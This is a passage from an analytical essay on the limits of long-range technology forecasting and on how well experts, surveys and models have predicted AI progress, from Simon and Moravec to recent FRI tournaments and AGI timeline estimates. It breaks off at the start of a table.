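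Gordon and Helmer defended the method against the charge of "undue averaging". They argued that experts who disagree with the majority can give their reasons, so the group rejects an unusual opinion only if its holder fails to justify it. They admitted that they had not followed this principle closely enough. Even if followed closely, the principle would favour people whose evidence others already accept. In 1934, for example, Szilard had no element to demonstrate his chain reaction, so he probably could not have persuaded a panel of physicists by post.

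Expert panels sometimes split into two camps. The Institute for the Future's *Future Now* reports that Helmer thought a Delphi survey would still be useful then, because it would clarify the reasoning behind each position. That is true if readers can see the split, but a median can hide it. If ten experts say 10 years and ten say 60, the median is 35 years, which nobody on the panel believes.

### Extending a trend through a break

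A forecaster who extrapolates a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Imagine two countries with identical records of battery costs from 1990 to 2026. In one, costs keep falling at the old rate. In the other, a chemist discovers a new material in 2031 and costs fall by 90%. Any rule for extending the curve from 2026 must give both countries the same forecast. More data or a better-fitting curve wouldn't help a forecaster in 2026 tell them apart, because they don't differ until 2031.

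The range around the forecast doesn't help much in showing the risk of a jump either, because the forecaster usually estimates it from past fluctuations in the same data. A careful forecaster could add the chance of a jump, but at the rate of 0.1% a year that AI Impacts found for large jumps, that chance is about 2% over twenty years. A range meant to contain 68% of outcomes leaves out 16% at each end, so adding a 2% chance of a jump hardly changes it, and the published chart still doesn't show that a jump is possible.

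Forecasters who extend a trend can also miss the end of rapid progress. Kay points out that travellers usually crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and could cross in six hours by jet in 1969. In 1999 the service was essentially the same, with more comfortable seats. The 1960s forecasters he criticises expected giant supersonic jets and personal flying platforms.

Asking experts instead of fitting a curve doesn't fully solve the problem, because their intuitions also depend on recent events. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, RAND's panel on war estimated the chance of a major war. After those seven fairly calm months, none of the members who answered both times raised their estimate for the next ten years, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure. Departing from the trend can also make a forecast worse. The population panel expected growth to slow sooner than a simple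 extrapolation would suggest, which is one reason its figure for 2000 was too low.

### Scenarios and the test of plausibility

Scenario writers can describe several futures, but they still have to choose what will differ between them. In a common version of the method, a workshop lists the forces that might shape the next thirty years and picks the two that seem most important and most uncertain. Combining two possible outcomes for each force gives four scenarios.

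Suppose a workshop starts with thirty forces that could shape the future and builds four scenarios by varying two of them. The other 28 may appear in the stories, but the writers don't vary them systematically. If one of them is a possible breakthrough in energy storage, the team may assume in all four scenarios that it doesn't happen. The four worlds will still look very different, so a reader may think the team has covered the range of possibilities. Varying more forces soon becomes unmanageable, because ten forces with two outcomes each produce 1,024 combinations.

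The writers then usually drop scenarios that seem implausible, because sponsors won't plan for a story they don't believe. But people judge plausibility by what they already know, and a discontinuity often depends on something they don't. Until 1986, a scenario with superconductors working at 90 kelvin would have contradicted the accepted theory. RAND's weapons panel applied a similar filter, dropping 26 of the 58 developments its members suggested because a majority thought them infeasible, ineffective or both.

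Plausibility is also a poor guide to probability. A writer makes a story more convincing by explaining how each event leads to the next, but every added event makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario depends on five events, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A bare statement such as "something will make long-range missiles useless by 2050" is more probable than any detailed story of how that happens, though less persuasive.

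Many teams try to compensate with wild cards, events that seem improbable but would have large effects. It is hard to choose ones that are improbable enough. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) describes forecasts about 2025 that futurists wrote for clients in the 1990s. The futurists began with 83 assumptions they considered highly probable. To stretch the clients' thinking, they added 24 that were only "slightly less probable".

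Helmer worked on cross-impact analysis, a more systematic way of connecting events. Experts estimate how much the occurrence of event i would change the probability of event j, and record the answer as x(i, j) in a square table. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (Helmer, 1977) recommends the method where no good theory links the subjects, as when transport depends on energy supplies and on people's values. Unlike a list of separate forecasts, the table can show that one breakthrough would make several others more likely. But thirty events require 30 × 29 = 870 estimates, and the table contains only events that somebody has already thought of. Helmer acknowledges that the analyst may choose the wrong ones.

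### Weak signals and false alarms

Horizon scanning should avoid some of these problems, because scanners start from new material rather than a list of expected events. The idea of looking for weak signals goes back to Igor Ansoff, a management scholar who wrote in 1975 about how companies could avoid strategic surprises. He argued that a company that waits for clear information may have no time to respond. He advised companies to begin with cheap, flexible measures while a threat is still vague, and to do more as it becomes clearer.

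A scanning team has to find the few signals that matter among many that don't. Suppose a good team examines 1,000 signals in a year, of which 5 point to something important, and it flags 80% of the important signals and only 10% of the others. It will correctly flag 4 signals and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 995, so only about 4% of its alerts will be real.

With a stricter standard, the team might flag only 1% of the unimportant signals but also only 40% of the important ones. It would then issue about 12 alerts, 2 of them real. The share of real alerts would rise to about 17%, but the team would miss three of the five important signals. To make half of its alerts real while still catching four of the five, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.4%.

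No sponsor will act on 104 alerts, so someone has to shorten the list. If the team picked 15 at random, it would keep fewer than one real signal on average. In practice experts choose, and if they choose what seems plausible, they reintroduce the plausibility filter that scanning was supposed to avoid. Judgement may still help a great deal, because in the formally evaluated scan that the International Science Council cites, 5 of the 15 issues became much more important.

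Ansoff later described three filters between a signal and a decision. An organisation sees only what its collection methods can detect. Its managers then tend to dismiss what doesn't fit their experience. Finally, people with power can keep unwelcome information from influencing a decision. Either of the first two filters could have stopped penicillin in 1937. A committee concerned with industry may not have searched medical journals, or may have seen Fleming's paper and thought it a curiosity.

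### Nerve, imagination and credibility

Gordon and Helmer's reading list included Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which gives two reasons why experts wrongly call things impossible. In a failure of nerve, experts have all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Clarke's examples include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that no known combination of materials, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. In a failure of imagination, the decisive fact is still undiscovered, and experts don't allow that it might exist. Clarke put Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in this second category.

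The distinction helps show what each method can be blamed for. An observer in the 1940s who refused to believe the calculation showing that a missile could cross an ocean would have shown a failure of nerve. A panel that decides feasibility by majority vote makes such failures more likely. A better panel in 1937 couldn't have supplied the missing facts about fission, though its members could have admitted that facts might be missing.

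But forecasters can have nerve and still be wrong. The RAND space panel had plenty, and so did Clarke when he predicted robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Forecasters who follow every argument to its conclusion will miss fewer discontinuities, but they will also predict many that never happen.

A foolish forecast hurts an organisation's reputation more than an omission does, because the forecast stays in print under the organisation's name and few people notice what was left out. In a 2020 article for RAND, Bauman wrote that the forecast of gravity control "clearly missed the mark" and attributed it to a single panelist, though the panel as a whole had given it a median date of 2063. Bauman didn't mention the suggestion about miniaturised electronics that RAND had dropped. Anyone who wants to keep a sponsor's respect therefore has a reason to leave out strange ideas.

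Sponsors can also punish unwelcome content directly. Accounts of the dispute over Global Trends differ, but the team behind it was disbanded after its superiors objected to a draft. These are single incidents, and they don't show how often concern for credibility removes a discontinuity from a study. Gordon and Helmer were surprised that their panel had not rejected gravity control outright, but they published the forecast anyway, which is some evidence against this explanation. A better test would compare everything participants suggested with what the organisers printed, and ask the organisers why they made each cut. Few organisers publish their discarded material as RAND did.

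### Is foresight meant to predict?

Practitioners often reply that this criticism misses the point, because foresight is meant to widen people's thinking rather than to predict. This reply dates back to the Delphi surveys. Gordon and Helmer said they were mapping possible futures rather than predicting a single one. In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, Helmer (1967) was more interested in how forecasts shape society than in making them. Gordon (1989) recalled hoping in 1963 that the field would give people a better understanding of what they couldn't know, along with better forecasting tools.

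Helmer's 1977 paper makes the most careful case for long-range forecasting, answering critics who lost faith in it after forecasters failed to foresee events such as the 1973 oil embargo. He argues that planners always rely on some view of the future, even if they never state it, so a study is worthwhile if it improves on that view at all. He would judge a study by how well it separates the uncertainty that planners could remove from the uncertainty they cannot. For example, a forester deciding whether to grow trees for timber or paper can't know what demand will be in forty years, but can avoid planning as if it were certain.

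This is a reasonable defence of making forecasts with probabilities. As evidence that the probabilities were good, Helmer also reports that a survey at the Institute for the Future checked earlier Delphi forecasts and found that about 60% of the events given a 60% chance had happened. But he cites a 1970 article comparing studies from 1964 and 1969, so the check covered only about the first five years. Mullins judged about 16% of the expert forecasts in the 1964 study correct over the full period.

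The defence is harder to accept when sponsors also want early warning. Gordon and Helmer claimed that their forecasts "should lessen the chance of surprise", and the UK Ministry of Defence makes a similar claim today. An organisation that promises fewer surprises can't fairly say, after a surprise, that it was only trying to broaden minds.

The usual evidence that foresight broadens people's thinking is weak. Gordon and Helmer wrote that their questions had been thought-provoking for many participants, "or at least we like to think so". The futurists who added 24 forecasts to stretch their clients' thinking later graded all 107 forecasts on whether they were coming true, which measures accuracy but doesn't show whether any client thought differently.

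A proper test would need a comparison group. Researchers could randomly assign half of forty planning teams to a foresight exercise and have the other half spend the same time on ordinary planning. Before and afterwards, each team would list developments that could upset its plans and give each a probability. Five years later, judges who didn't know which teams had done the exercise would check how many of the important developments each team had listed and whether it had acted on them. If the exercise works as its defenders say, the teams that did it should have missed fewer developments or changed course sooner.

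Such a test couldn't measure how well the exercises prepare people for the largest jumps, because those are too rare. If each technological trend has a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, a hundred trends would produce an average of only half a jump in five years. The researchers would have to count smaller surprises, such as an unexpected competitor or a sudden fall in the price of a component, and assume that people who cope better with those would also cope better with a discontinuity. The results would still be better evidence than participants' opinions of whether the workshop was stimulating.

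## How well have forecasters anticipated progress in AI?

In the 1960s, many leading AI researchers and RAND's 1964 panel wrongly expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. Since about 2022, forecasters have mostly erred in the other direction, and AI systems have passed tests years before experts expected. A planner therefore can't correct AI forecasts by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. Most forecasts for 2040 and later, which matter most to long-horizon foresight, can't be checked yet.

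### Predictions made between 1957 and 1999

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon also predicted, wrongly, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite his 1965 book on automation for this prediction, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, dates it to 1960.

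Simon's forecast is less extreme in context, because he was predicting what machines could do, not that employers would stop hiring people. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face. But the machines of 1985 could not do most human work at any price.

In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years, his central estimate moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

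Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate the hype about AI in this period. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. By 1977, his colleague John McCarthy was saying it would take five to 500 years.

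Famous researchers' forecasts may not have represented the views of their field. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a poll that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the next year. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed the results as a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie described the method only briefly.

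The 27% were wrong, since no such machine existed in 1992. The 50 years ended in 2022, and few people would say that a machine had reached adult human intelligence by then, so the most cautious group was probably right. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median respondent expected the machine in about 2014, which was too early, but by much less than Simon's forecast.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made a long-range forecast that turned out well. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to match the brain's processing speed in the 2020s. He based his estimate of that speed on the retina, which seems to process about ten images a second, detecting an edge or a movement at each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take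 a billion instructions a second (1,000,000 × 100 × 10). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

A graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion calculations a second. These calculations aren't equivalent to the instructions Moravec counted, but his forecast was about right. He had extended the trend in chips even though engineers warned in the 1970s and again in 1996 that progress would soon end. Gwern (2026), an independent writer on AI, calls a similar forecast that Moravec made in 1988 "remarkably accurate".

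He was less successful at predicting what the hardware would do. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In 2010 people could buy small robot vacuums, but no robot that did all these chores. He had a century of data on the price of computing, but no comparable record of how well robots did housework. He also expected a machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

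Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 show a similar weakness. Assessors rated just over half of them false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The 34 assessors were unanimous on only five of the 105 statements, all of which they rated false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. Some assessments would have changed within a year for reasons unrelated to technology. For example, Kurzweil predicted that most teaching would be remote, which was false in 2019 but arguably true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

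Researchers have had more success with narrow abilities that they can measure. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes most past attempts to forecast AI as ineffective, but cites one exception. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. They were forecasting only two years ahead and had thirty years of ratings, whereas nobody has a comparable rating for general intelligence.

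### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this idea on 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single date for human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

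They also rejected another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. They seem to have misread a column that marked whether each prediction relied on "expert authority" or on something else, such as a model. Some people, including Kurzweil, appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

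Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the type of person who made them. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
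| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still sees a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except "Others", though he describes the data as incredibly sparse. The tendency is strong among people who work on AGI or write about the future for a living. Nearly three-quarters of other AI researchers chose a different period.

The collection isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Michie's poll alone had far more respondents than the collection has predictions from the same period. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes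 that researchers did not just predict every year that AI was twenty years away.

Armstrong and Sotala also distrust expert dates for reasons that don't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no such feedback. They also argue that people estimate fairly well how long work will take when it mainly needs money and effort, but less well when it needs a new idea. Researchers still disagree about which kind of work AI needs. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52% of 103 AI researchers polled in October 2026 thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and 19% thought current methods were enough.

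### What governments expected

Government foresight exercises expected AI to become more useful, but rarely said when it might match people. The 2012 edition of the American Global Trends series, which looked ahead to 2030, focused on information, automation and manufacturing, resource, and health technologies. Under automation it discussed robots, self-driving vehicles and 3D printing. Two months before the report was published, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, starting the current period of rapid progress in AI. The analysts had almost no time to take this result into account.

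The 2014 edition of the British Ministry of Defence's study expected robots to be as common in 2045 as computers were when it was written. The 2021 edition of Global Trends, looking to 2040, expected AI applications to benefit almost every aspect of life and listed runaway AI among possible threats to human survival. Both editions correctly identified AI as important, but their statements would be hard to score and would not have helped a minister decide whether to prepare for human-level AI in 2030 or 2060.

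The 2016 US government report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. If "decades" means at least twenty years, the arrival of general AI before 2036 would prove the forecast wrong. The report gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether the experts thought an earlier arrival had a 1% or a 20% chance.

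### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some give the probability for fixed years, and others give the year for fixed probabilities. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

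| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% year for all tasks | Years ahead | 50% year for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, gives 2059 for the 2022 result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2060. This difference is trivial compared with the change that followed. The expected wait fell by 27 years over the eight years from 2016 to 2024.

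The surveys questioned different samples, which may explain part of the change. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues. For the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues at AI Impacts checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

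The last column gives more reason to doubt the dates than the sampling does. AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2024 respondents put that date 56 years after the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. People may picture a laboratory system when they think of tasks and a world without jobs when they think of occupations. This small change in the question changed the answer much more than eight years of evidence did.

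*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. That is close to AI Impacts' results for 2023 and 2024, and 11 to 21 years earlier than its result for 2016. But Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than outperforming people at everything. They also polled different groups, including people who attended AGI conferences. A chart combining these surveys would show the median date moving later and then earlier, but not whether anyone had changed their mind.

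Some forecasts from the 2023 survey can soon be checked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents gave AI at least an even chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building from scratch a website that takes payments, writing a song that listeners can't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and downloading and adapting a language model without help. Respondents also put a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2027, so its absence then would not be evidence that they were wrong.

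Researchers may not even agree on whether the forecast event has happened. In the October 2026 poll, 22% of respondents said that AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower bar than AI Impacts' definition sets.

### Two models that disagree a hundredfold

Instead of asking experts for a date, some forecasters build a model from quantities that are easier to estimate. The most influential model for AI is the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It compares the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI with the amount someone could afford. Let R be the number of calculations the training would require with today's methods, C(t) the number a developer could afford in t years, and h the time in which better methods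 halve the requirement. Training becomes affordable when

C(t) ≥ R · 2^(−t/h).

Suppose the computation required is a million times what anyone can afford today, a gap of about 20 doublings. If spending doubles every 2 years, computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and better methods halve the requirement every 3 years, the gap shrinks by 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3, or about 1.23, doublings a year and closes in about 16 years. A requirement a thousand times larger would add only about 8 years, because all three trends are exponential. The forecast depends as much on these trends continuing as on the size of the requirement. Spending can't double forever, so Cotra capped it at a share of national income.

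Nobody knows R, so Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors. The smallest is the computation a person's brain does while they grow up. At an estimated 10^15 calculations a second for about a billion seconds (32 years), that is 10^24. The largest, about 10^41, is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. At the pace in the example, going from the smallest to the largest would take about 46 years. Of the four anchors in between, one uses the amount of information in the human genome, and three use the size of the brain with different assumptions about how long a task the AI must attempt before it learns whether it succeeded.

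In 2020, Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. This was partly because she changed what she was forecasting, having decided that a less capable system, one that could automate AI research, would be enough to transform the world. She also thought that shorter training tasks might be enough to produce such a system.

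Some parts of the model can already be checked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That exceeds the smallest anchor, yet GPT-4 did not transform the economy. This hardly counts against Cotra, who gave the smallest anchor very little weight and adjusted it upwards. Researchers can compare spending, chip prices and training methods with her assumptions every year, but, as with Moravec's forecast, such comparisons can't show whether enough computation will produce the right kind of AI.

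In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten things that they thought must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. They estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
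| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% |
| Depressions do not stop it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend theirs by saying that its steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that they adjusted each probability to fit a world in which the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they rated war and regulation as more likely in a world close to AGI.

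The result depends heavily on whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted their estimates enough. If every estimate moves halfway to certainty, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%, the product is 12%, thirty times their figure. They would call those numbers unreasonably high, but people tend to underestimate how much one success raises the chance of the next. For instance, an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child might also be cheap to run, and an AI that could do most office work would probably help design the robots.

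Cotra's 2022 probability for 2040 is more than a hundred times as high as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's for 2043. The forecasts differ partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were answering an Open Philanthropy contest question about AI that does nearly all valuable work for what human workers cost, which they took to include physical work and deployment at scale. They also estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, compared with Cotra's 10^15 and Moravec's 10^14, so a machine that matches the brain would be at least 100,000 times as expensive to run in their model as in hers. If neuroscientists could settle how much computation the brain does, the two forecasts would probably move closer together.

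Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, while the contest judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. The outcome may not do much to show which forecast was better. If transformative AGI doesn't arrive by then, that result will be only 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of 0.4% as under one of 10% (0.996/0.9), which is very weak evidence for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. If it does arrive, that result will be 25 times as likely under the 10% forecast.

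### Forecasts that have come due since 2022

The best-documented short-range test is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group. It brought together 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts in AI and other fields. They gave probabilities for events over the next few years and for human extinction by 2100. In 2025 FRI scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI doing as well as it did by mid-2025.

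| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated progress. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. The median superforecaster expected AI to achieve the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

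The same general improvement in language models raised all of the scores, so anyone who missed it was likely to get all four questions wrong. The four failures are therefore not independent, and the experts' lead over the superforecasters also rests on little more than a single event.

FRI's later project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys computer scientists, economists and others every month. Its forecasts are close to being tested. In spring 2026 it asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The measure is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes four times out of five. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year,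 the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. METR added a new model, Anthropic's Mythos, on 8 May, while some participants were still answering. Those who answered after that had better information than those who answered in April, which makes forecasters harder to compare. FRI thinks recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

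FRI first reported that its expert panel saw a 23% chance of AI following a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that FRI changed this wording after criticism, to match the question the experts had answered. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress was the closest of the scenarios. This is a forecast of colleagues' opinions, so an expert who was certain of slow progress could still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose rapid progress.

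Experts' forecasts also differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

Test scores have sometimes risen so fast that a forecast was out of date within a year. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Epoch had declared the test saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.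 But the corrections alone couldn't explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

The second example is less convincing. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. But OpenAI announced in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the test, so a near-perfect score probably reflects some memorised answers.

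Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress was about 65% of the forecast pace. A later check found that it was closer to 75%. A development that the scenario places 24 months ahead would take 37 months at 65% of the forecast pace and 32 months at 75%.

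A delay of eight to thirteen months is a serious error for a company planning next year's products, but it makes almost no difference to a ministry that had been planning for 2055. Even with the slower pace, the scenario was closer to what happened on these measures than a forecast of slow progress would have been. But it is a weaker check than the tournament, because it is only one scenario and its forecasters graded it themselves.

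### What short-range errors show about long-range forecasts

There is more than one way to correct long-range forecasts using these short-range errors. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents put high-level machine intelligence 38 years away, in 2060. That same year, the tournament's experts put the Olympiad gold medal eight years away, and it took three.

The error is consistent with three different corrections to the forecast. If all AI progress is faster than experts think by a constant factor, the 38 years shrink to 38 × 3/8, or about 14, and the date becomes 2036. If experts were only about five years behind on what AI could do, the date becomes 2055. If the last obstacles are unrelated to what the tests measure, such as building cheap robots, the date may not change.

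Moravec's record is a reason not to apply the constant factor automatically. He correctly forecast computing power more than twenty years ahead but expected household robots far too early. Anyone who checked only his hardware forecast in 2010 would have thought him a reliable guide to robotics. AI researchers also choose tests that are hard but measurable, then work to raise their scores on them, so scores may improve faster than untested abilities.

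FRI found no clear relation between tournament participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due and their estimates of long-run risk. Their short-range scores therefore can't show whose view of 2100 to trust. But a weak relation would be hard to detect, because so few AI questions had resolved and most participants were wrong in the same direction.

The errors are much better evidence that forecasters are overconfident than of when AGI will arrive. A superforecaster who gave a 2.3% chance to something that happened three years later was far too sure it wouldn't happen. It would be surprising if the same person could justify near-certainty about AI thirty years ahead. This counts as much against a 0.4% forecast for AGI by 2043 as against confidence that AGI will arrive by 2030.

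To learn how short-range errors carry over to long-range forecasts, researchers need people who forecast the same kind of progress over several time horizons and grade each forecast when its date arrives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the few who do. In 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, reaching to 2050, and he began grading them annually with Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. One person's record can't establish a general rule, and his longest-range forecasts won't come due for another 24 years.

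## Is a twenty-to-forty-year horizon adequate for advanced AI?

A study that looks ahead to 2055 is adequate for advanced AI only if the technology arrives by then, forecasters can say something reliable about so distant a year, and readers get enough warning to prepare. On current forecasts, a horizon of thirty to forty years has roughly an even chance or better of covering the arrival of human-level AI. But forecasters can't reliably date that arrival, and whether readers get enough warning depends less on the horizon than on how often organisers revise the study and how quickly readers can respond.

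### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in spring 2026, using a demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

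Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has a question about what is probably an easier target. According to a copy of the question on another site, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the first requirement is that a single system pass for a person in a two-hour conversation that includes text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. Metaculus also has a question about a "weakly general" system.

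The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI companies will reach a milestone on the way to AGI that it calls Automated Coder. A company has reached this milestone if it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the table, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast comes from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and his colleague Brendan Halstead's comes from the next update, in August.

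| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast (middle half in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
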